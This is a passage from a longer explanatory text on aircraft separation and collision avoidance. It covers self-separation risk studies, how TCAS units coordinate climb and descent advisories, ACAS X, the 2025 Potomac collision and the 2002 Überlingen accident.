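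According to the same paper, each crew in the threefold traffic would have to change its plan or course about 11 times an hour, or about 33 times with the 60-knot wind error. NLR's busiest simulator runs had nine conflicts an hour. Blom and Bakker's risk estimates used simulated pilots, so it is unclear whether real crews could keep up with a new manoeuvre every two minutes.

### Which settings mattered

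Nobody had built the system yet, so Blom and Bakker could not know its final settings, and they varied six groups of them one at a time. Higher speed, larger or smaller navigation errors, and a planning distance of 6 miles instead of 5 had little effect on the risk of collision. Doubling the speed of crew reactions made little difference with two aircraft, but with eight it removed some of the breaches between 2.5 and 3 miles.

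The tactical minimum had a large effect. When it was 5 miles instead of 3, risk began to fall steeply at 5 miles, even in dense random traffic. Fitting in more aircraft therefore did not require reducing today's minimum.

Collisions came from broken equipment. In head-on encounters, making the equipment ten times as reliable cut the estimated collision risk tenfold, and making it a hundred times as reliable cut the risk a hundredfold. The number of breaches of the 3-mile minimum stayed the same, because minor breaches mostly came from ordinary errors and delays.

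The model began with these failure probabilities, which Blom and Bakker based on an American standard and an earlier study of the Mediterranean design:

| What fails | Who loses it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Everyone | 1 in 100,000 |
| Broadcast channel, through overload | Everyone | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Broadcast transmitter | One aircraft | 1 in 20,000 |
| Broadcast receiver | One aircraft | 1 in 20,000 |
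| Separation computer stops | One aircraft | 1 in 20,000 |
| Separation computer gives corrupted results | One aircraft | 1 in 20,000 |

### The failure that every aircraft shares

The broadcast channel is the least likely item in the table to fail, but its failure is the most dangerous. Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course. Each can lose track of the other in four ways: its own receiver fails, its computer stops, its computer goes wrong, or the other aircraft's transmitter fails. The chance of this is about one in 5,000 for each aircraft, so the chance that separate faults affect both at once is about one in 25 million. An overloaded channel makes both aircraft lose track of each other, and at one in a million it is 25 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single fault defeats safeguards that otherwise back each other up.

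Staged simulation can also miss a failure of the communication channel. Blom and Bakker used about 570,000 starting runs for the threefold traffic. The channel had a one-in-a-million chance of being down at the start of a run, so probably none of the runs began that way. The finding that no aircraft came closer than 2 miles to each other therefore probably covers only aircraft that could still communicate.

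To fill the gap, they ran ordinary simulations with the channel down from the start, so that collisions were frequent enough to count, and multiplied the results by one in a million. The collision risk in dense traffic therefore comes from this separately calculated addition, and depends directly on how reliable the channel is assumed to be. Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) later treated global failures separately in much the same way when estimating collision risks for drones.

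The addition covers only the broadcast channel. Satellite navigation is also a shared service, and its probability of failure in the table is ten times as high. Aircraft have inertial navigation as a backup, so satellite failures may add little, but Blom and Bakker did not calculate their effect separately for random traffic.

### Measuring the result against a safety target

ICAO's target for new en-route systems is at most 5×10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from loss of separation in each of three dimensions (two horizontal and one vertical), or 15×10⁻⁹ in total. The target does not count any help from TCAS.

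Blom and Bakker tightened it to allow for growth. If traffic increases fourfold and the number of accidents must not rise, the risk per flight hour has to fall to a quarter:

3 × 5×10⁻⁹ / 4 = 3.75×10⁻⁹

The simulation included only level flight, so it covered the two horizontal dimensions. Two thirds of 3.75×10⁻⁹ is 2.5×10⁻⁹, or one fatal accident per 400 million flight hours.

The estimate for A3 at three times the 2005 density, with a tactical minimum of 5 miles, was five times higher, at about 1.25×10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or one in 80 million flight hours. This is somewhat below the actual rate for 1980 to 1999, which Blom and Bakker put at about 1.7×10⁻⁸. But with four times as many flight hours, it would still mean nearly three times as many accidents, which is why they lowered the target.

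Blom and Bakker suggest two ways to close the gap. Engineers could make a failure of the broadcast channel five times rarer, at one in five million, or a future TCAS could make up the difference. They had assumed that TCAS already cuts the risk by a factor of at least 3.5, so the new version would have to cut it by a factor of 17.5. The second option would help only if TCAS kept working when the broadcasts failed. It would also count collision avoidance as part of the case for the separation method, which ICAO's rule is meant to prevent.

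Blom and Bakker conclude that A3 can safely handle three times the 2005 traffic if the equipment meets these conditions. The iFly final report's summary omits the conditions and says the project "has demonstrated" that self-separation can safely handle very heavy traffic. The detailed results support only the conditional claim.

### What the model leaves out

All the simulated aircraft fly level at the same altitude and speed. This makes the problem harder because no aircraft can climb to avoid a conflict, but also easier because no climbing or descending traffic cuts across. The simulation also leaves out weather. A line of thunderstorms would block many of the headings that the tactical layer needs, for all the aircraft in the area at once.

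Every aircraft also carries the new equipment and runs the same algorithm, and every crew follows the rules. There is none of the mixed traffic that caused trouble in NLR's transition experiments, and no crew waits for someone else to move.

Blom and Bakker acknowledge that the experts who reviewed their model had also helped to build it, and that nobody had yet compared its behaviour with independent data. The estimate of five times the target could easily be wrong by more than a factor of five, in either direction. Comparisons between settings are probably more reliable, since many of the model's errors would affect both settings.

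### Running the same system from the ground

The comparison most relevant to decentralized coordination is in the later paper, where Blom and Bakker moved A3's planning and avoidance algorithms from the aircraft to a control centre on the ground, which sent instructions to the crews. They expected the centre's ability to solve all the aircraft's conflicts together to make up for any harm from the extra radio traffic, but the ground version performed far worse than A3.

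A separate team then improved the ground version. It now calculated compatible solutions for all the aircraft involved before sending anything, sent the most urgent instructions first, and no longer held urgent ones for a controller's approval. At first the results still had a tail of close approaches that A3's did not. Most came from rare cases in which a pilot took much longer than the average 5.7 seconds to act on an instruction. After more adjustments, including a planning distance of 6 miles, the ground version could probably handle heavy traffic safely, but it never quite matched A3.

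The ground version also needed much more reliable equipment. The baseline failure probability for an aircraft's transmitter was one in 20,000 under A3 and one in 100 million in the ground version. When a transmitter fails under A3, the aircraft can still receive the other aircraft's signals and avoid them. In the ground version, the centre can no longer track that aircraft or keep it separated from others.

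Part of this gap comes from assuming that the ground centre has no radar data. A real one usually does, and Blom and Bakker accept that the strict requirement concerns the broadcast transmitter and the radar transponder failing together. The ground version also started from algorithms that others had designed for use in the air. The result is good evidence that centralizing a decentralized system can make it worse, but weaker evidence about a system designed to be central from the start.

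### What became of free flight

Airlines did get part of the freedom that RTCA proposed in 1995. Breil, Delahaye and colleagues (2016) noted in *Multi-agent Systems for Air Traffic Conflicts Resolution by Local Speed Regulation* that parts of Europe already used free route airspace, where an airline can plan its own path instead of following a network of fixed routes. Free flight also included responsibility for separation, but controllers still separate the traffic in free route airspace.

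Self-separation made much less progress. Blom and Klompstra wrote in 2011 that it was being introduced steadily in some quiet airspace, but Sunil later reported that the research had not led to self-separation in service. *A Review of Function Allocation and En Route Separation Assurance*, a 2016 NASA study by Lewis, Aweiss and colleagues, found that crews flying under instrument rules were generally not responsible for separation. Crews had no training in solving complicated traffic problems without help, and until shortly before the study they had no reliable way to see other aircraft electronically. The study considered systems that might be feasible between 2025 and 2035, in which people would mostly still make the decisions. The American shutdown of November 2026 showed how much still depended on the ground.

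Lewis and colleagues also reported a sense that progress towards any advanced system had stalled, including ones that would automate the controller's work on the ground. They cited a 2014 finding by the FAA's inspector general that the agency had not yet decided how to divide responsibility between air and ground. Without that decision, nobody can meet ICAO's requirement that there be no doubt about who the separator is.

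Cost also held self-separation back. Both schools of researchers agreed that it would make quiet airspace safer, so airlines could have started there. But Blom and Klompstra point out that an airline has little reason to buy equipment for airspace where its aircraft hardly ever fly. The equipment would pay for itself in busy airspace, where the two schools disagreed about whether self-separation was safe.

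## TCAS: how two aircraft agree which one climbs

Unlike self-separation, TCAS has been in airline service since the early 1990s. The full system is TCAS II, which US airliners with more than 30 seats must carry. A simpler version warns of traffic but does not advise a manoeuvre.

Work on collision avoidance intensified after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS, early designs lacked a reliable radio link for arranging compatible manoeuvres. Later designs worked in staged tests, but would have raised too many alarms near busy airports and protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. In the mid-1970s engineers turned to transponders, the radio units that answer ground radar. Every airliner and many small aircraft already had one, so an airline that bought the new system gained protection from most traffic without waiting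 for others to buy it.

### Tracking and the time to closest approach

A TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio about once a second. The delay before each reply gives the distance. The reply normally includes the other aircraft's altitude, and the antenna gives a rough bearing. The unit uses successive replies to calculate how fast the distance and the difference in altitude are shrinking. Because it measures distance from the reply delay, a false satellite position, which could defeat both safeguards in free flight, does not affect that measurement. TCAS is still vulnerable to a false altitude report, because it has no other source for the other aircraft's altitude.

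TCAS issues alerts according to the time left, which engineers call tau, and not according to distance alone:

range tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) / closing speed (knots)

vertical tau (seconds) = 60 × altitude difference (feet) / vertical closing speed (feet per minute)

When both times fall below a threshold, the crew gets a traffic advisory, the spoken words "Traffic, Traffic", and starts looking for the other aircraft. At a lower threshold, a resolution advisory (RA) gives the crew a vertical manoeuvre to fly. The thresholds depend on altitude:

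| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 seconds | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 300 feet |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 300 feet |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 350 feet |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 400 feet |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 600 feet |
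| Above 42,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 700 feet |

Longer thresholds give more protection but also more unnecessary alerts, especially low down, where aircraft routinely fly closer together.

Tau fails when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots have a range tau of three minutes, yet a small turn by either could bring them together within seconds. TCAS therefore also sets a minimum distance, which is 1.1 miles for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude. Aircraft closer than this meet the range test at any closing speed. Similarly, aircraft with a small enough difference in altitude meet the vertical test at any vertical closing speed. Tau also doesn't account for how far to one side the aircraft will pass, so since version 7.0 a filter has removed many advisories against aircraft that will miss by a wide margin.

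The two aircraft from the free-flight example are again closing at 960 knots, but now at 35,000 feet and on exactly the same track. The crews get a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the closest approach, at a distance of about 12.8 miles, and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds, at about 9.3 miles. The free-flight computer would have alerted them five minutes before the closest approach, at 80 miles.

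The logic assumes that a pilot begins to respond within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of gravity, and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. In 35 seconds this moves the aircraft about 710 feet. The target vertical separation at this altitude is 600 feet, so a response from one crew would be enough. If both crews respond, in opposite directions, the aircraft could pass about 1,400 feet apart.

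### Choosing a direction and a strength

The sense of a resolution advisory is its direction, up or down. To choose it, the unit projects the other aircraft's path to the closest approach and calculates the separation its own aircraft would have if it climbed or descended. It normally selects the sense that gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get the required separation without doing so.

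Suppose one aircraft is flying level at cruising altitude and a second, 200 feet above it, is descending at 500 feet a minute. In 35 seconds the second aircraft will be about 90 feet below the first one's present altitude. If the first aircraft climbs, they will be about 800 feet apart by then, and if it descends, about 620. TCAS advises the descent, because 620 feet is enough and neither aircraft has to pass through the other's altitude. If the second aircraft were descending at 1,000 feet a minute, a descent by the first would give only about 330 feet, so TCAS would advise a climb and the cockpit voice would add the word "crossing".

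In a crossing manoeuvre, both aircraft are briefly at the same altitude, so a late or weak response is more dangerous. Chludzinski (1999), in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7*, analysed about two million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, timed to be as hard as possible for TCAS. In one class of encounter, where the aircraft would not have crossed if left alone, every near collision (a pass within 100 feet vertically) involved a crossing advisory. Under the new Version 7 logic, however, at most about 1 percent of crossing advisories ended in a near collision.

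After choosing the sense, the unit chooses the strength that disturbs the flight least while still giving enough separation. A level aircraft may need only "do not climb", while an aircraft climbing towards another may need to level off. If neither is enough, the advisory is to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet a minute.

The unit keeps recalculating. If the other aircraft manoeuvres so that the advisory no longer works, the advisory can strengthen to 2,500 feet a minute or reverse direction. Once the aircraft have enough vertical separation, the advisory weakens. In the cruise example, with both crews responding, the aircraft would be 600 feet apart after about 19 seconds, and the advisories would change to "Level Off". This helps keep them away from other traffic, which may be only 1,000 feet above or below. Early studies of radar data had suggested that 90 percent of advisories required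 an altitude change of less than 300 feet, but in airline service the FAA found that crews often moved much further and disrupted the controllers' work. Version 7.0 was designed to reduce the number of advisories and the size of the manoeuvres.

### Agreeing on opposite directions

A TCAS unit can do all of this against an aircraft that has only a transponder. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units must also select opposite senses, which they do by exchanging messages once a second for as long as the advisory lasts. Each message restricts the receiver's options. A unit that has selected a climb restricts the other to downward advisories.

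The procedure is short:

1. Before choosing a sense, the unit checks whether it has received a restriction.
2. If it has, it selects the sense that the restriction allows.
3. If it has not, it chooses from the geometry, as it would against an aircraft without TCAS, and sends its own restriction.
4. If both units turn out to have chosen the same sense, the one with the higher Mode S address reverses.

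A Mode S address is a 24-bit number that identifies an aircraft's transponder. Version 7.0 added an exception to the second step. Under certain conditions, a unit may overrule a choice that would make the aircraft cross.

The two units usually detect the threat at slightly different times, so the later one takes the remaining direction. But in the cruise example, the aircraft are at the same altitude, and climbing and descending look equally good for both. Suppose their addresses are 5 and 9 and both choose to climb in the same second, so their messages cross. Aircraft 9 has the higher address, so it changes to a descent and sends a new restriction, while aircraft 5 keeps climbing. The rule only has to ensure that exactly one aircraft changes, so it ignores which one is better placed to descend. Identical AI agents that make the same choice also need a rule that makes exactly one of them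 change.

The units agree only on which aircraft goes up and which goes down, and each calculates the strength of its own manoeuvre. Two units with different software can therefore work together as long as both interpret the restriction on direction in the same way.

### Why only one reversal

Before version 7.0, two TCAS units could not change their senses once they had agreed on them. Designers had assumed that pilots would follow the advisories, but some did not, which could leave one crew following an advisory towards an aircraft that was moving the wrong way. Version 7.0 therefore allowed reversals. When the geometry changes, only the unit with the lower address may start a reversal, and the other must follow. This prevents both from reversing at once, but it also means that the higher-address unit cannot act first, even if it detects a problem sooner.

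The first version Chludzinski tested did not limit the number of reversals, and some pairs of aircraft kept reversing until time ran out and ended in a near collision. A limit of one reversal stopped this, but most of the harm came from single reversals. In 846 of the encounters with reversals, the aircraft would have passed 500 feet apart without TCAS. Of these, 258 ended in near collisions, only 10 of which involved more than one reversal.

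With the limit in place, a common class of encounter still produced 68 near collisions in 87 encounters with reversals. Engineers then let a unit reverse earlier if its own aircraft had moved against the advisory while the pilot was still reacting. After that change, the same class produced 6 near collisions in 856 encounters with reversals. Reversing earlier made far more difference than limiting reversals. The engineers kept the limit because a safety analysis found no benefit from further reversals and the programme office considered them undesirable for pilots. Version 7.1 extended the reversal logic again after the Überlingen collision, which the next section covers.

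### Agreement over a link that can fail

Radio messages do not always arrive, so two aircraft can have trouble confirming that they agree. Computer scientists call this the two-generals problem. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy-held valley. They win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes to attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The other sends a confirmation, but then needs to know that the confirmation arrived.

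No finite exchange of messages can guarantee that both generals agree to attack. Suppose one could, and take the shortest that works. Its last message may be lost. The general who sent it cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without receiving it, or the guarantee would fail. But then the exchange would work without its last message, so it was not the shortest.

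This result applies to TCAS too, but two aircraft need less certainty than the generals. A general who attacks alone is defeated, so it is safer to wait. In the cruise example, a crew that climbs alone still gains about 710 feet, while waiting leads to a collision. Each unit can therefore advise its crew before the other confirms.

Earlier versions held back an advisory for up to three seconds so that the units could finish coordinating. Chludzinski reports that the designers dropped this delay in version 7.0 because the geometry could change in three seconds, and an analysis had found a negligible chance that both units would choose the same sense at the same instant. As a result, a crew may occasionally see an advisory reverse almost immediately, and the designers relied on pilot training to handle this.

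If no message arrives, each unit chooses from the geometry alone. The manoeuvres are often still compatible, because the upper aircraft climbs and the lower one descends. Repeating the messages also makes it less likely that all of them are lost. If one message in ten were lost at random, five in a row would be lost only once in 100,000 times, but repetition does not help if the transmitter is broken. The aircraft are still in danger if both units choose the same sense while the link is down. The tie-break cannot resolve this, because neither unit receives the information that would trigger it.

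TCAS uses the geometry of the encounter first and the addresses only to break ties, which results in fewer crossings than a rule based on addresses alone. If the aircraft with the higher address always descended, these messages would be unnecessary, but that aircraft would be the upper one in about half of all encounters, and the pair would then have to cross.

### What all the aircraft must share

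The aircraft coordinate without a controller or ground station, but they depend on a centrally arranged address system. Every address must be unique worldwide, because the tie-break needs one aircraft to have a higher address than the other. Addresses are 24-bit numbers, which allows about 16.8 million of them. ICAO allocates blocks of addresses to countries, whose authorities assign them to individual aircraft.

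A registry also depends on each transponder sending its assigned address. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reported in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that the transponder of one Army helicopter near Washington had been switching intermittently between its assigned address and a wrong one since at least October 2023. The board recommended regular checks of the addresses on military aircraft.

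The units must use the same radio frequencies and message format. Regulators must also certify that each version of the logic works with the others, because versions 6.04a, 7.0 and 7.1 have all flown in the same airspace. Chludzinski's tests included pairs with different versions for this reason.

The shared frequencies could also become overloaded, because ground radar uses them too. TCAS handles this without a central controller. Each unit broadcasts its address every eight to ten seconds and counts how many others are within about 30 miles. As the count rises, each unit transmits less often and at lower power. According to the FAA, the aim is to keep TCAS from blocking any transponder more than 2 percent of the time. Every unit follows the same formula, and a standards body chose the 2 percent limit in advance.

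### Where the protection ends

The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number that would occur without it. That figure includes some that TCAS itself causes. It also depends on pilots responding as the logic expects, and on the equipment in the other aircraft:

| Other aircraft's equipment | What TCAS II provides |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | Nothing |
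| Transponder that does not report altitude | Traffic advisory only |
| Transponder that reports altitude | Resolution advisory, without coordination |
| TCAS II | Coordinated resolution advisory |

TCAS is much less likely to cause a near collision when both aircraft have it. In one of the classes Chludzinski studied, version 7.0 turned a safe pass into a near collision in about 0.18 percent of encounters when both aircraft had TCAS, and in about 0.95 percent when only one did.

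Avoiding several threats at once is harder. Two aircraft can stay apart if one goes up and the other goes down, but a third may have no free direction left. TCAS looks for a single advisory that works against all the threats, or combines two, such as "do not climb" and "do not descend". The FAA acknowledges that the result may not give the intended separation from every aircraft. Chludzinski's two million encounters all involved pairs, so they don't test this case.

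Near the ground, descending can be more dangerous than the other aircraft, so TCAS stops advising descents below 1,100 feet. It gives no resolution advisories at all below about 1,000 feet (900 feet for a descending aircraft and 1,100 feet for a climbing one).

### The January 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. This was the helicopter whose transponder had been sending two addresses. The wrong address could not affect a tie-break because the helicopter had no TCAS unit for the jet's to coordinate with. The rules did not require it to have one.

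According to the NTSB's report, in the last two minutes the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was still 6.5 miles away and one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The crew said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. This made the helicopter crew responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, the role ICAO calls the separator, with no minimum distance to maintain. The two crews were on different radio frequencies and could hear the controller but not each other.

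The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory 19.2 seconds before the collision, with the aircraft about a mile apart and the jet about 450 feet above the ground. TCAS could not issue a resolution advisory at that height. The pilots had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy turning to line up with the runway. The helicopter was hard to see against the city lights. The NTSB concluded that TCAS worked as designed but could not prevent the collision because of its alert criteria and the altitude cut-off. The NTSB thought the crew would probably have followed a resolution advisory, which might have saved both aircraft.

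The cut-off dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground set off advisories in arriving ones. Many transponders can now report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had changed the cut-off. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that a newer system with a cut-off of 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent in a simulation of the accident. One accident cannot show how many unnecessary advisories a lower cut-off would cause elsewhere, and the NTSB asked the FAA to study that before requiring any change.

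The missing advisory was only the last failure. According to AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable*, the NTSB mainly blamed the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. A helicopter flying the route at its maximum recommended altitude could pass only about 75 feet below an approaching airliner. From 2018 to early 2025, helicopters on the local routes came within 500 feet of airliners five to six times a month. The planning layer had created the conflict, and pilots had to avoid a collision by sight at a height where the collision avoidance layer was mostly switched off.

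### ACAS X, the successor

The newer system in the simulation was ACAS X. TCAS compares tau and other measurements with thresholds that engineers set by hand, while ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of numbers. ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) describes the table as optimized against a probabilistic model of the airspace.

To build such a table, engineers assign a much larger penalty to a near collision than to alerts, reversals and other disruptions. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach. For each combination of altitude difference, vertical speeds, time left and current advisory, it calculates the average future penalty of every possible advisory, allowing for the different ways the aircraft might move. In flight, the unit estimates the current situation and selects the advisory with the lowest penalty. Engineers can adjust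 the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts by changing the penalties, without rewriting hundreds of rules.

ACAS X also uses the positions that aircraft broadcast, but it checks them by interrogating each aircraft's transponder. If a broadcast position disagrees with its own measurements, it uses the measurements instead. Only checked positions may lead to a resolution advisory, so a false broadcast should not produce one.

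Coordination hardly changes under ACAS X, because its units have to work with the thousands of TCAS units already flying. The main difference is that ACAS X sometimes lets the unit with the higher address start a reversal when the geometry changes, which TCAS never does. The unit may do this only before it has received a restriction from the other aircraft or after the other aircraft has cancelled it. ICAO reported that ACAS X led to about 20 percent fewer near collisions than TCAS 7.1 in simulations, and to fewer unnecessary alerts.

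The standards for ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, were finished in 2018. The NTSB found that no ACAS Xa units were in operation as of January 2026. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment that aircraft could not use in Europe. The FAA no longer certifies new TCAS designs, but manufacturers may keep producing the existing ones, and no rule requires airlines to switch. The NTSB has asked the FAA to require ACAS X on both new airliners and those already flying. The version for helicopters, which also reduced the risk in simulations of the Washington accident, did not yet have a finished standard.

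## Überlingen: when the controller and the automatic advice disagree

Two TCAS units can coordinate opposite manoeuvres, but the aircraft move apart only if the crews carry them out. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. The wreckage fell near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, and all 71 people died. Both aircraft had working TCAS version 7.0 units, which had selected a climb for the Tupolev and a descent for the Boeing. But a controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend just before they received the advisory to climb.

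Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the collision from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

### One controller, two workstations

Controllers in Zurich handled that part of German airspace. Two were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest in a lounge when traffic eased, which managers had tolerated for years. The other was working at two neighbouring workstations, each with its own radio frequency, and rolled his chair between them.

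The controller had cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet. The Tupolev's crew first called him about 20 seconds after the Boeing levelled off. The Tupolev was then 64 miles away at the same altitude, on a crossing track, but he did not notice the conflict. For more than three and a half minutes after that call, an ordinary instruction to descend would still have kept the aircraft properly separated.

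The controller was occupied with a delayed Airbus approaching the small airport of Friedrichshafen. He tried seven times to phone the airport but could not get through, because technicians had switched off the main telephone system for maintenance and the backup was faulty. Without his knowledge, the same maintenance work had also disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. The BFU estimates that this warning would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe did get a warning on their own system and tried eleven times to phone him, but the telephone outage blocked their calls too. They did not broadcast on the emergency frequency, because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

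### The last fifty seconds

The Tupolev's crew noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision, and they later saw its lights. The Boeing's crew had probably not noticed the Tupolev. The Boeing's copilot left his seat for the toilet twelve seconds before the first alert.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | |
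| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend. TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend". Captain complies | Finishes the instruction |
| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS advises a climb. Instructor: "He is guiding us down" | | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the instruction |
| 25 | Instructor acknowledges it | | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
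| 19 | | | Reports the other aircraft ahead to the right, when it is ahead to the left |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb". Copilot repeats that it advises a climb | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor was in command and handled the radio, while the captain he was supervising flew the aircraft. The copilot who objected sat behind them and had no duties on this flight. Six seconds after the advisory, the captain pulled back on the control column, which briefly stopped the descent from steepening. This may have been a late response to TCAS, though the BFU thinks he was only adjusting the rate of descent. A second later the controller repeated his instruction more urgently, and the discussion ended.

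The controller could not see either advisory. TCAS equipment could already send advisories to the ground automatically, but that function was not in use, so he depended on the crews to tell him by radio. The Boeing's crew reported its advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. The captain was flying alone at first, and then the controller and the Tupolev's crew were occupying the frequency. The transcript accompanying *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* shows both Boeing pilots starting the message together, with the wrong call sign, while the Airbus was calling on the other frequency.

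Radar did not help either, because the display updated only every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing clearly descending 8 seconds before the collision. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned his attention back to the Airbus.

### Two plans that each worked alone

The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, late as it was, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the first advisories would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The danger came from combining the two plans:

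| | Boeing stays level | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | About 1,100 feet apart | Collision |
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | About 700 feet apart | About 1,400 feet apart |

The 1,100 feet is the height the Tupolev actually lost. The two figures in the bottom row assume 35 seconds of the standard response to an advisory.

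In this encounter, any rule about which instruction to follow would have saved both crews if they had shared it, even one that always put the controller first. Whether the controller and TCAS agreed was nearly a matter of chance. TCAS sent the Boeing down because its reported altitude was 25 or 50 feet lower than the Tupolev's, a difference too small for the controller to have seen. The Tupolev was the natural one for him to send down because the Zurich centre's flight strip already showed it descending to 35,000 feet a little later, under a Swiss rule about altitudes on its route. If the reported altitudes had been the other way round, TCAS would probably have agreed with the controller and advised the Tupolev to descend.

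The same combination had occurred over Japan seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller meant to tell one Japan Airlines aircraft to descend, but used the flight number of another. The crew of that second aircraft, a Boeing 747, began to descend and kept descending when their TCAS advised a climb. The other crew, in a DC-10, followed an advisory to descend. It was daylight, and the pilots avoided each other by sight, passing less than 200 metres apart. The 747's sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people, but nobody died.

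### Why the advisories did not reverse

Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory that had stopped working, but it often failed to do so in cases like these. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, a 2006 conference paper by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, explained why and counted 12 known events of this kind since the end of 2000, including the Japanese one.

Each unit predicts its own aircraft's path on the assumption that its pilot will follow the advisory, but makes no such assumption about the other aircraft. The Boeing's unit detected that the Tupolev was descending too, and advised a steeper descent to get below it. The Tupolev's unit kept calculating, correctly, that a climb would resolve the conflict, but both aircraft were descending.

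The rule that only the unit with the lower Mode S address may start a reversal then made the situation worse. The BFU lists the addresses as 154F38 for the Tupolev and 894012 for the Boeing, so only the Tupolev's unit could start a reversal. The Tupolev's crew was not complying with that unit's advice, and the unit's calculation did not trigger one.

Version 7.0 also required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically, in the new direction, before it would reverse its advice. The designers had added this and other conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. But two aircraft that start at the same altitude and descend at the same rate never get 100 feet apart vertically. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude for almost the entire descent.

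### What the rules told the crews

The BFU gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the advisory. The BFU also found underlying failings. The management of the Zurich centre had not ensured that enough controllers were at their posts, and the international rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

ICAO's technical annex warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. But ICAO's operating procedures, which pilots were more likely to know, let them use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Neither document covered what to do when an advisory contradicted a controller. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority. The Tupolev's flight manual went further,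 calling the correct execution of controllers' instructions one of the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS an additional instrument.

According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, both crews were following the procedures they had been taught. This slightly overstates how good the procedures were, because the Tupolev's manual also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. Its crew had two rules they could not both obey, and no rule for choosing between them. They had practised with TCAS only on the ground, without a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had trained in a simulator, but neither crew had practised responding to a contradictory instruction from a controller.

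Chris Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), commissioned by EUROCONTROL, argued that the BFU had concentrated on the crews' responses and on staffing, and had offered little guidance on assessing the risks of such maintenance work beforehand. Johnson also thought that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses that resembled the accident. A clear rule for the crews would have prevented this collision, but the controller would still have been working without his warning or his telephone.

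### The order of authority since Überlingen

In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow an advisory regardless of whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after it. ICAO changed its operating procedures in late 2003. Pilots must now respond to an advisory immediately, follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre in the opposite sense.

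The main exception is that a crew need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings therefore take priority over TCAS advisories. Each of these hazards can destroy an aircraft on its own, and TCAS has little or no information about them.

TCAS has several advantages over a controller at this stage. It updates its measurements every second, whereas the Zurich radar updated every 12 seconds. It also advises both crews at once, without having to address them one after the other as a controller does. TCAS issues an advisory only after ordinary separation has failed, so the controller's understanding of the situation may be part of what went wrong. In the Japanese case, the controller's instruction was the mistake.

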